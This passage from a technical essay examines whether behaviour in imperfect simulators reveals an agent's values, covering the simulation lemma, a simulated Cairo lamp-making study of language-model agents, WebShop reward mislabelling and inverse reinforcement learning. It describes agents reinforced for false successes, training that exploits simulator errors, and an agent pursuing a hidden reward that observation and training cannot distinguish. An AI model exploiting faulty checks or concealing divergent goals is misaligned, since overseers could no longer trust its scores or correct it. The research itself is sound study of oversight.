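Violation rates are hard to interpret even within one simulator. Before extra training, the policies that Peng and colleagues tested avoided violations in 78–83% of simulated trials but almost never finished a task. Much of their apparent safety came from never touching the objects. If a policy freezes more often in simulation than in reality, its simulated violation rate will be too low, regardless of how it handles objects. Comparing only the trials in which the robot touches something might give a better correlation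 between simulated and real violation rates.

Success rates can also hide a difference in safety on a real robot. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot with a safety layer that overrides risky movements. The robot succeeded in 61.1% of 18 real runs and never collided. With the layer switched off, it succeeded just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs. A robot can also succeed while wasting energy, as with the four-legged robot that walked well but wasted about a quarter of its battery power.

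### Correlating the tradeoff itself

Defenders of predictivity can reply that all this shows only that people correlated the wrong quantity. The method works for any quantity that researchers can measure in both simulation and reality, including a tradeoff. For the delivery robots, researchers could measure the longest detour each robot accepts to avoid a bump, as before. If the robots that accept longer detours in simulation also accept longer ones in reality, the simulator is predictive for that tradeoff.

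This reply seems right, but a correlation doesn't measure scale. If every robot's inferred penalty for a bump is six times higher in simulation than in reality, as in the earlier example, the correlation will still be 1. The team could correctly rank the robots by how careful they are, but greatly overestimate how careful each one is and deploy one that isn't careful enough. A few real measurements could correct this overestimate if it is the same for every robot.

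Measuring tradeoffs in reality also takes many more trials than measuring success. Kadian and colleagues ran 45 real trials per model, enough to measure a success rate of 65% with a standard error of about 7 points. At a rate of 0.05 bumps per trip, however, 45 trips would produce only two or three bumps. Estimating that rate to within 25% takes the roughly 1,200 trips calculated earlier. At 6 minutes each, that is 120 hours per model, or 135 eight-hour days for nine models, compared with five days for the original experiment. Viola's minimum of 19 policies would take 285 days. These figures cover only one bump rate, and measuring a tradeoff also requires trials with several detours. For comparison, *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) checks its simulator with 250 real runs spread over four versions of a policy.

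Combining real and simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method that runs some trials both in simulation and in reality, then uses the differences to correct a larger set of simulated results. The paired results had correlations of 0.72 in one experiment and 0.59 in another. In theory, even unlimited simulation could then replace only about half of the real trials in the first experiment and a third in the second. Simulation replaces the fewest real trials for the measures it predicts worst. If the correlation for bumps were as low as 0.09, it would replace less than 1% of them.

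An option that needs fewer real trials is to use the simulator only to choose finalists and then test those in reality. Viola estimates that this would save between 21% and 100% of the real trials in seven of eight robot comparisons, if the published success rates were exact. But the finalists have to include the right robot. If the hospital kept the two of its three robots that did best in simulation, judged by either success or bumps, it would discard A, the only one that rarely bumps into people in reality.

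## The view that only errors the agent meets matter

To find out whether a simulator ranks robots correctly, engineers need real trials of many robots, most of which the hospital will never use. Some researchers use a narrower test, which counts only the errors that the robot in question encounters and that affect its decisions. By this test, a simulated hospital with a badly modelled car park could still be good evidence about a robot that never goes outside.

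*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an early formal version of this idea. It treats two models as equivalent if, for a chosen set of policies and functions, an agent would update its estimates of future reward in the same way with either model. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television plays static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but can predict every policy's reward perfectly. A less accurate simulator may even be more useful. *DT²* (2026) reports that simulators trained partly to rank policies ranked them significantly better, with a modest loss of fidelity.

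All of this concerns reward. If the view also held for values, an agent's behaviour in simulation would show its priorities accurately as long as the errors it met were too small or too rare to affect its choices.

### The simulation lemma

The main theoretical support for the view is a theorem called the simulation lemma. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the first version in 2002. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) proves a version suited to agents with long, complicated tasks.

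Suppose an agent with policy $\pi$ carries out a task of $N$ steps and ends with a score between 0 and $R_{\max}$. At step $t$, $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The one-step error $\varepsilon(h_t, a_t)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any event that could come next. If the robot bumps into someone 5% of the time in simulation and 30% in reality, the error for that step is 0.25. Then

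$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right| \le R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}_{\text{real},\pi}\left[\varepsilon(h_t, a_t)\right].$$

The expectation is over what happens when this agent acts in the real world, so each error counts in proportion to how often the agent meets it. An error in a corridor the robot never enters doesn't count.

To prove this, Ahmed and Khalil run the agent in both worlds at once, linking the random events so that the two runs stay identical for as long as possible. At each step, the runs separate with a probability equal to the one-step error. Ahmed and Khalil then assume the worst case, in which one run earns the maximum score after separation and the other earns nothing. The gap in average score is therefore at most $R_{\max}$ times the chance that the runs ever separate, and that chance is at most the sum of the chances at each step.

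For the delivery robot, the gap equals the bound. A trip down the busy corridor scores 8 points without a bump and −12 with one, a range of 20. With an error of 0.25, the gap can be at most 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, which is the difference between the robot's 7 points in the simulator and 2 in the hospital.

The bound soon becomes too loose to be much use as tasks get longer. With a maximum score of 10, 50 steps and an error of 0.01 at each step, it allows a gap of $10 \times 50 \times 0.01 = 5$, or half the maximum. Some of the looseness arises because the bound adds up the chances at each step as if the runs could separate more than once. The chance that they separate at some point is only $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 0.395, which lowers the limit to 3.95. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) applies the same reasoning to tasks that continue indefinitely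 with discounted rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, the original lemma allows a gap of 99 points out of a possible 100, and the paper's bound allows about 50.

No bound that uses only these quantities can be lower, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches theirs. In one world the agent earns a point at every step forever, and in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a state where it never earns anything again. Most simulator errors are probably less harmful than that, but the lemma gives the same limit whether a taxi arrives a minute late or never comes, so the true gap may be far below the limit.

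### Lamps in Cairo

The lemma is a reason to build a simulator from a record of the situations that an agent reaches. Ahmed and Khalil did this with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model. In October 2026 they had it manage two human workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it made two. They then built Memphis, a simulation of the first two shifts, in which another copy of the model plays the workers, the shops and the city.

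A language model that makes up a city as it goes will fill in missing details differently each time. In one early trial, it generated a city where the workers couldn't find the delivery address without the internet, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. So Ahmed and Khalil gave the model a file of facts. Anything the workers had seen, such as a shop's stock and prices, is the same in every trial. For things the workers hadn't seen, Ahmed and Khalil draw values from plausible ranges, with new values for each of five versions of the city. They also tell the model to make setbacks, such as sold-out shops, happen at the rates they counted in the real project.

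Ahmed and Khalil divide the remaining error into three kinds. Bias is how far the model departs from the facts in the file. In one trial, a simulated technician refused three times to take on more wiring, although the file allowed it. Estimation error comes from things the workers saw only a few times. Real technicians missed 3 of 5 promised times, so the true rate could be from about 27% to 85%, and narrowing it to within 10 percentage points would take about 13 projects like this one. Coverage error comes from situations the workers never saw, such as a shop whose stock comes from a guessed range. None of their checks measures coverage error.

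Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without help and 9.2 with a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, delivered 2.2 without the hint and 4.6 with it.

Separate copies of Opus checked every trial against the file and found few errors likely to have changed the number of lamps. But they couldn't catch mistakes in the file itself. For example, the simulated technicians who wired Sol's lamps in the final round kept all 20 of their promised times. Ahmed and Khalil replayed the hinted trials with technicians who were late as often as the real ones were. Delays of 30 to 60 minutes, as in the real project, lowered the count by only about 0.04 lamps per trial, because the agents had ordered the wiring days before they needed it. Delays of about two hours on the day of collection lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 lamps.

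This fits the view well. The simulator was badly wrong about technicians, but the error hardly affected agents that ordered early. An agent that left the wiring until the last afternoon would have been much more exposed to it, and its schedule would have looked reckless in Cairo.

In two of the five unhinted trials in the final round, Sol turned down ready-made stands as too expensive and fixed lights to water bottles instead. An onlooker might also mistake this for caring more about saving money than about making usable lamps. But Sol bought many more stands when given the hint, which advised comparing a stand's price with the whole budget. The refusals therefore seem to reflect, at least partly, a poor estimate of what a stand was worth. In the real project, Sol had also bought only one of the five stands in a shop. But Ahmed and Khalil point out that some of this resemblance comes from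 the simulation's design, which made stands scarce because they were scarce in Cairo.

They also acknowledge that they have no evidence yet on whether an agent that does well in Memphis would do well in Cairo, because the only real project they can compare against is the one they built the simulation from. Since they don't estimate the one-step errors, they can't get a numerical guarantee from the lemma.

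### False successes in a simulated shop

Simulator errors are easier to measure when the simulated environment is itself a computer program. WebShop is a benchmark in which a language model searches an online catalogue and has to buy a product with the requested attributes, options and price. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in an imitation of WebShop, where a second language model generates each page and predicts whether the purchase succeeds. They used the original program as the real environment, though its purchases are also simulated.

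To check a simulated attempt, they reset the original program to the same task and replayed the agent's recorded actions. If an action was impossible in the original program, such as clicking an option that didn't exist, the page stayed the same and the replay continued with the next action. They then compared the outcome with the simulator's label. They did this for 9,216 attempts by nine versions of the agent, each of which tried 128 tasks eight times. The simulator had mislabelled between 4.4% and 14.0% of attempts, depending on the version.

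How much a wrong label matters depends on how the agent learns. The training method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task and gives it an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts have the same label, every advantage is zero and the labels teach the agent nothing.

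Suppose eight equally long attempts include two true successes, and the simulator mislabels one of the failures as a success. The mean rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.48, so every advantage changes:

| Attempts | Advantage with correct labels | Advantage with one false success |
|---|---|---|
| Two true successes | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The mislabelled failure | −0.58 | +1.29 |
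| Five other failures | −0.58 | −0.77 |

If the mislabelled attempt bought the right shirt without choosing the requested size, training encourages skipping the size as strongly as it encourages a correct purchase. An agent trained on many such errors would seem indifferent to the requested option, or more interested in finishing quickly than in getting the order right. The designers' rule, however, counts a purchase as a success only if it meets every requirement.

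In one recorded error, the task was to buy a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood for less than $20. One attempt bought a children's protein shake listed at $100, and the simulator marked it as a success. Replaying the attempts changed that attempt's advantage from +0.24 to −1.64. An agent that learned from the original label would seem not to care about price. But a missing option isn't always due to a simulator error. In another task, an agent trained only in the original program found the right product but also failed to set the requested style.

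Mao and colleagues checked 1,152 groups and found at least one wrong label in 434 of them. Correcting the labels changed the advantages in 422 of those groups. In the other 12, every label was wrong in the same direction. For one task, the simulator reported all eight failures as successes, so the advantages were zero with either set of labels. This supports the view that only errors the agent meets matter, because one wrong label could mislead the agent about every attempt in a group, even though eight wrong labels did not mislead it at all.

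Another check found that the clickable options in the simulator differed from those in the original program in 456 of 512 attempts from one training run, but only 11 labels were wrong. Someone who looked only at the pages would probably reject the simulator, even though its labels were nearly all correct. However, the wrong pages also seem to have affected learning. When Mao and colleagues corrected the labels in half of the groups but kept the simulated pages, the agent's final success rate was 54.0%, compared with 63.5% when those groups used the original program for both pages and labels. Each figure comes from a single training run.

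The simulator also made more errors as the agent trained in it. False successes rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts after 30 training updates to 131 after 75, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The agent's improvement at the task might explain some of this increase, but between updates 30 and 60, its true success rate on other tasks rose by only about two-thirds, while false successes more than tripled. The most likely explanation is that training reinforced behaviour that the simulator wrongly counted as successful.

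Mao and colleagues used these results to decide which attempts to check during training. When they were limited to checking a quarter of the groups and chose those whose advantages a check was likely to change most, the agent reached a success rate of 61.0%, compared with 53.5% when they chose groups at random. When they were limited to an eighth of the groups, random choice did slightly better.

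### Training the simulator against the agent

Mao and colleagues corrected errors after an agent had met them. Dann and colleagues try to find the errors first, by treating the construction of a simulator as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy $\pi$ whose simulated reward is as far as possible from its real reward. The other adjusts the simulator $\widehat{M}$ to make that gap small. If $M$ is the real world and $V_\pi$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$, the aim is

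$$\min_{\widehat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M})\right|.$$

Engineers normally train a simulator to predict its data well on average. Such a simulator can be right 99% of the time and still get one crucial transition wrong, and an agent may learn to visit that transition repeatedly.

Dann and colleagues prove three main results about the game. The first is that, over repeated play, the average gap eventually falls below a fixed limit if the simulator player learns to do about as well as the best single simulator chosen with hindsight. The limit depends on how good that best simulator is, so it may be high if no available simulator can represent the real world.

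The second result bounds the gap for every policy in a chosen set, provided the training data cover the situations those policies reach. The bound grows with a coverage constant, $\kappa$. If a policy spends half its time in dense crowds but only 1% of the data come from them, $\kappa$ is at least 50 and the guarantee is at least 50 times weaker than with perfectly matched data.

The third result suggests where to collect more data. Dann and colleagues consider an explorer that earns a reward equal to the simulator's error at each step. They prove that the largest gap any policy can produce is at most a constant times the highest total reward the explorer can earn. They call this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, so the route that earns the explorer the most reward need not be the one that misleads engineers most. In a hospital, the explorer would also have to spend its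 time where real people behave least like simulated ones, so it could often bump into them.

Dann and colleagues trained simulators for five control tasks on data with few examples of awkward events, such as a foot hitting the ground. Their method reduced prediction error in those awkward regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. Under the view discussed here, their pendulum simulator was better than the ordinary one, because its error in the awkward region was less than half as large, even though its average error was higher.

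In another experiment, they trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators and then tested them in the "real" environment, which was itself a physics simulator, MuJoCo. With their method, the policies came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks, while the baseline failed on three. The baseline differed in both how it collected data and how it learned from the data, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

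### A different agent meets different errors

The lemma gives a separate bound for each policy. A simulator that is accurate enough for a cautious robot may be useless for one that drives into crowds, because the second meets errors that the first avoids. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that adds a term for the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. If that difference is large, the bound is weak even if the simulator fits the data closely.

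There is some evidence of this in practice. In Memphis, Opus spent a larger share of its time than Sol did on businesses the real workers had never dealt with, so more of its score probably rests on the simulator's guesses. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) found that simulated outcomes under a company's deployed policy were better calibrated for products that policy had managed than for products managed under an older one. Part of that difference was to be expected, because the real outcomes for the second group came from the older policy.

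Training creates the same problem because it changes the policy at every update. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits. The walking robots that strayed from the recorded data are an extreme example. Singh found that simulators that predicted recorded data better mostly produced worse policies. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) makes a similar point about learned rewards, which need to be more accurate the harder an agent optimises against them.

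A theoretical result suggests the problem is hard to avoid. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, in worlds with a finite number of states and actions, almost any imperfect simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, even among policies close to the best. The exceptions are simulators that rank every policy correctly and cases where all policies score the same.

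Some of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious one becomes possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the simulator's largest one-step error is $\delta$. A reversal is serious if the simulator prefers one policy by more than $\tau$ points and reality prefers the other by more than $\tau$. No serious reversal is possible if the agent's effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

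$$\frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$, this limit is 11 steps. Making the simulator ten times more accurate extends it only to about 33. The common discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100. These limits cover every possible pair of policies, and an agent may never find a pair that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. But training searches for policies with high simulated scores, so it is more likely than a random search to find one that the simulator overrates.

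Defenders of the view can accept all this and recheck the simulator whenever the policy changes. Ahmed and Khalil recommend doing so for any training in a simulation like Memphis, collecting new real attempts as the agent improves. This resembles the repeated validation that engineering standards would require, though it can skip parts of the simulator the current agent never reaches.

### The right score with the wrong tradeoff

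Simulated scores can match real scores perfectly even when the simulator changes the tradeoff behind them. Suppose a different simulator of the hospital has two errors. The busy corridor has a bump rate of 0.05 instead of 0.30, and slow simulated doors make the short route take 7 minutes instead of 2. The short route then earns an average of $10 - 7 - 20 \times 0.05 = 2$ points, as in the real hospital. The long route's score is also right, so a robot trained there learns to take the long route, which is the correct choice.

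The simulator still cannot show what a robot cares about. In the real hospital, a robot that takes the long route must count a bump as worse than losing 10 points. In this simulator the short route is slower as well as more dangerous, so even a robot that gave bumps no weight would avoid it. A robot that always took the quickest route would therefore pass a safety test in the simulator, but in the real hospital it would take the short route and hit somebody on three trips in ten. Dann and colleagues' game would not reveal the problem if its policies could only choose between the two routes, because it compares total scores calculated with the designers' penalty for a bump.

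A supporter of the view could reply that engineers should compare bumps and minutes separately. The lemma allows this because its proof works for any quantity with a known maximum. The error in the bump rate would then be obvious in this example.

The method works less well for rare harms, because the lemma limits the absolute error and not the percentage error. Suppose the one-step errors over a whole task add up to 0.01. On a score with a maximum of 10, the simulated and real results differ by at most 0.1 points, which most engineers would accept. But the chance of injuring someone during the task can also differ by 0.01, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 in the simulator could be about 1 in 100 in reality. An observer who used the simulated figure to infer how much weight the robot gives to avoiding an injury could overestimate that weight by a factor of about a hundred.

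Comparing quantities separately also misses errors in options the agent rejected, such as the busy corridor for a robot that always takes the long route. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) gives a condition for a simulator to pick the best of several options: the simulator's largest error on any option must be less than half the best option's real lead over the next best. In the original hospital example, the long route leads by 3 points, so errors below 1.5 points are safe, but the flawed simulator's error on the short route is 5 points.

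## The sceptical view that behaviour under wrong dynamics does not reveal values

Different rewards can produce identical behaviour under one set of dynamics and conflicting behaviour under another. A safety team could therefore record everything a robot does in a simulator and still not know what it is trying to achieve. Sceptics conclude that if a simulator's dynamics are even slightly wrong, no amount of behaviour in it can guarantee a correct inference about an agent's values.

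The sceptics' case comes from the theory of inverse reinforcement learning, mostly from papers by Joar Skalse, Alessandro Abate and colleagues. These papers are mainly about inferring people's preferences, so using them to judge trained agents is an extension. The extension is small, because *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the move from simulation to reality as an example of where its results apply.

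### How an observer infers a reward

Besides the dynamics, inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward turns into behaviour. Most methods use one of three models based on $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards.

- **Optimality:** the agent always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$.
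- **Boltzmann rationality:** the agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.
- **Maximum causal entropy:** the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its choices, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$. The entropy $H$ is highest when the agent chooses evenly among its actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

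Suppose an agent chooses once between actions worth 0.9 and 0.7. An optimal agent always takes the better one. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 5$ takes it 73% of the time, and so does a maximum-entropy agent with $\alpha = 0.2$. These two models differ in longer tasks, where the maximum-entropy agent also gains from being able to vary its later choices. An observer who knows $\beta$ can work out from the 73% that the better action is worth 0.2 more than the other. From the optimal agent, the observer would learn only that the chosen action was at least as good as the alternative.

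Even an observer who knows the policy exactly can't determine the reward uniquely. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping, which gives an agent reward early and takes it back later. If a robot gains 5 points for entering a lift and loses 5 for leaving it, its choices stay the same when there is no discounting. The second, S′-redistribution, matters more here. An optimal policy is compatible with even more reward functions. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, because all actions are then equally good.

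Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same. An observer who picks the wrong reward from those that fit a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour will still rank every policy correctly under those dynamics.

### Moving reward between outcomes

The papers let a reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the state and action, so an action can pay differently depending on how it turns out. S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the action's average reward the same. Rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ by S′-redistribution under dynamics $T$ if, for every state and action,

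$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')].$$

Suppose an action in a simulator leads to outcome x with probability 0.9 and to outcome y with probability 0.1. In reality, each outcome has probability 0.5. The agent can instead choose an action worth 0.7 in both the simulator and reality.

| | Pays at x | Pays at y | Average in the simulator | Average in reality |
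|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reward B | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

In the simulator, an agent with reward A and an agent with reward B prefer the action by the same margin. All three models predict the same behaviour from both agents, so more trials in the simulator won't distinguish them. If the agents then learn the real odds, the one with reward A switches to the alternative and the one with reward B doesn't, even though neither agent's reward has changed.

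The two agents behave differently only if they can respond to the real odds. If engineers freeze both policies after training, both agents keep taking the action. To predict what a frozen robot will do, engineers need its policy and the real dynamics, but not its reward. The ambiguity about the reward matters when an agent keeps learning or plans with updated information, and when engineers want to reuse an inferred reward to train another agent.

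The same ambiguity may limit training as well as observation, though the papers don't make this argument. Suppose designers train an agent on reward A, but it comes to pursue reward B. In the simulator it behaves just as the designers want and earns the same average score as an agent pursuing A, so training doesn't consistently push it back towards A.

### Why the dynamics have to be right

Write $f^T$ for a behavioural model that uses dynamics $T$. It takes a reward and returns the policy of an agent with that reward. Suppose an agent with true reward $R^*$ learned its policy under dynamics $T_2$, while the observer assumes $T_1$. The observer looks for a reward $\hat{R}$ that explains the policy:

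$$f^{T_1}(\hat{R}) = f^{T_2}(R^*).$$

The observer hopes that $\hat{R}$ and $R^*$ have the same optimal policies in the world of interest, which has dynamics $T$. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in Theorem 3.7 of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if S′-redistribution under each model's own dynamics leaves its policies unchanged, nothing guarantees this when $T_1 \neq T_2$, whatever $T$ is. All three usual models meet that condition because they use only the average reward of each action. A risk-averse agent would be an exception, since it might accept reward A's gamble but refuse reward B's, which gives nothing nine times out of ten.

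Theorem 3.7 applies to an observer who watches a simulator-trained robot in the real world and assumes that its policy suits the real dynamics. An observer with the simulator's code can avoid that mistake by using the training dynamics, so that $T_1 = T_2 = T_{\text{sim}}$. But a result in the same paper about transfer to new environments shows that if $T_{\text{real}}$ differs from $T_{\text{sim}}$, optimising the inferred reward may still lead to the wrong behaviour in reality.

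The proof has four steps:

1. Pick a state and action for which the two worlds differ. List the probabilities of each next state as a vector $p$ for the simulator and $q$ for reality. Both vectors add up to 1, so neither can be a multiple of the other unless they are equal.
2. Let $v$ be the action's average reward in the simulator, and let $L$ be any number at all. Because $p$ and $q$ point in different directions, some set of rewards $r$ satisfies both $p \cdot r = v$ and $q \cdot r = L$.
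3. Giving the agent the rewards $r$ changes nothing in the simulator. In reality, a high enough $L$ makes the action the best one available, and a low enough $L$ makes it the worst. The same simulated behaviour therefore fits rewards with different optimal policies in reality, which proves the transfer result.
4. For Theorem 3.7, note that $T$ can equal at most one of $T_1$ and $T_2$. If it differs from $T_1$, the observer's own model leaves conflicting rewards open. If it differs from $T_2$, two agents with conflicting rewards can have the same policy, and any single answer from the observer is wrong about at least one of them.

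In the example, every reward that gives $r_x$ at x and $9 - 9r_x$ at y averages 0.9 in the simulator. Its real average is $4.5 - 4r_x$, which can be any number. For instance, a reward that gives 26.125 at x and −226.125 at y has a real average of −100. Skalse and colleagues show that if the dynamics differ for every state and action, the simulated behaviour places no limits on the average rewards in reality.

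Some other mistakes are harmless. An observer who assumes the wrong $\beta$ for a Boltzmann-rational agent will infer the wrong scale for the reward but still rank all policies correctly.

### Errors of any size

Theorem 3.7 treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it doesn't distinguish a small mistake from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate thought in 2023 that similar dynamics would presumably lead to similar policies, but left the question for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses it with a measure of the distance between rewards. The measure removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution, scales the rewards to the same size and halves the distance that remains. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.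 A reward that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from every reward that doesn't.

There is a proof that if the observer's dynamics are wrong by any amount, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. The observer therefore can't be sure of doing better than someone who assumes the agent cares about nothing.

They illustrate the problem with a robot on a grid. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. On a normal floor, it moves exactly as intended. Suppose one reward pays 1 point for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another pays −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 point under both rewards. On the normal floor, going right earns more under the first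 reward, and going left earns more under the second. An observer who had seen the robot only on the slippery floor couldn't tell which way it would try to go on the normal one.

An error in the discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose a robot gains an extra 99 points for entering a room and loses an extra 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99 the two changes cancel, but with 0.98 the robot gains 1 point by entering. As with the coupled simulators, changing the time step can introduce this error.

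Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can make the inferred reward almost the reverse of the true one. For example, an agent that barely prefers right to left behaves much like one that barely prefers left to right. This matters because observers have to estimate a policy from a limited number of trials.

### Limiting the possible rewards

These results describe the worst case. A single pair of conflicting rewards rules out a guarantee, even if the inference would be right for nearly every reward an agent might plausibly have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest considering only a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones, though someone still has to justify the choice of set. If the set contains no conflicting pairs, the method chooses only from the set, and the true reward has a 95% chance of being in it, the inference is right at least 95% of the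 time.

Researchers often restrict rewards to depend only on the state and action, not the next state. This rules out S′-redistribution, because rewards can't be moved between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues say their strongest transfer result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the next state.

This reply is weaker than it looks. Treat x and y as states of their own, and let the agent collect its reward there. Rewards A and B now depend only on the state, yet they still average 0.9 in the simulator and still come apart in reality. Skalse and Abate explain in their 2023 paper how this can happen. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution can combine into a change that neither could make alone under the restriction:

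$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

$\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. With no discounting, setting $\Phi$ to 1 at x and −9 at y turns reward A into reward B. In the simulator, the middle term is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, so the original action's reward doesn't change. If x and y were equally likely, that term would be −4.

A more helpful assumption is that an outcome is worth the same whatever action led to it. The observer can then offer a second action in the simulator that leads to x or y with even odds. An agent with reward A chooses the alternative worth 0.7 instead, while an agent with reward B accepts the new action. The delivery robot's many-route test recovered the exact bump penalty for this reason. But the assumption may not hold for a trained agent. For example, a robot might avoid bumping into people in corridors but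 not in lifts if training penalised only the bumps in corridors.

Other theorists have found conditions under which inferred rewards do transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives one condition for small changes in the dynamics after observing a single expert, and another for any change after observing experts in at least two sufficiently different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to their true one. With enough data, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's behaviour would suggest. The result excludes experts that always choose the same action in a given state, such as a robot that always takes its highest-scoring action, because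 the method needs some randomness to identify the reward.

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a result that helps to explain the disagreement. If the estimates of the dynamics and the policy are good, every reward that fits an expert's behaviour under the true dynamics is close to some reward that fits under the estimated dynamics. A small error therefore hardly shifts the set of rewards that fit. But the set may be large, and the observer still has to choose the right reward from it.

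### When the average error is small

Hong and colleagues asked whether an inferred reward becomes more accurate as the observer's model of behaviour improves. They first show that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, they can construct an agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. To do this, they change the agent's policy at exactly the actions that appear in the observer's data, a situation they consider unlikely in practice.

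Their good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Many ordinary policies seem to satisfy this condition, though Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which it fails. Where it holds, they prove that

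$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{\theta} - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D, \qquad D \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

The left-hand side is the average squared error in the numbers that define the reward. $D$ measures how far the agent's policy differs from the one the observer assumed, averaged over the states the agent visits, and $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more strongly on the reward. The second inequality applies when the agent has false beliefs about the dynamics. $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta$ is the largest error in the believed probabilities for any action.

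For a simulator-trained agent in the real world, $\Delta$ would be the simulator's error, so the error in the inferred reward would shrink as the simulator improved. This contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Skalse and Abate. But the limit is very loose for long tasks. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\Delta = 0.1$, the limit on $D$ is 10,000, far more than two such policies can differ.

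The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues used three versions of the lava grid world, each with the safer stopping point in a different place. In each version, they inferred how much the distant goal was worth to someone who underestimated the chance of a slip. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the difference between the policies. In one grid, the reward error rose unusually fast as the false belief got worse, but so did the difference in behaviour. The effect of a dynamics error on behaviour therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the dynamics error did.

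In Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, small differences in behaviour again led to small errors in what the observer inferred. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the flight path of an artificial pilot that misjudged how much its engines would accelerate the craft. Such a pilot can use too little power and fall short, so an observer who assumed the pilot understood the engines would put the pad in the wrong place.

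The final set of flights came from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position improved as the observer's model came closer to how these people flew.

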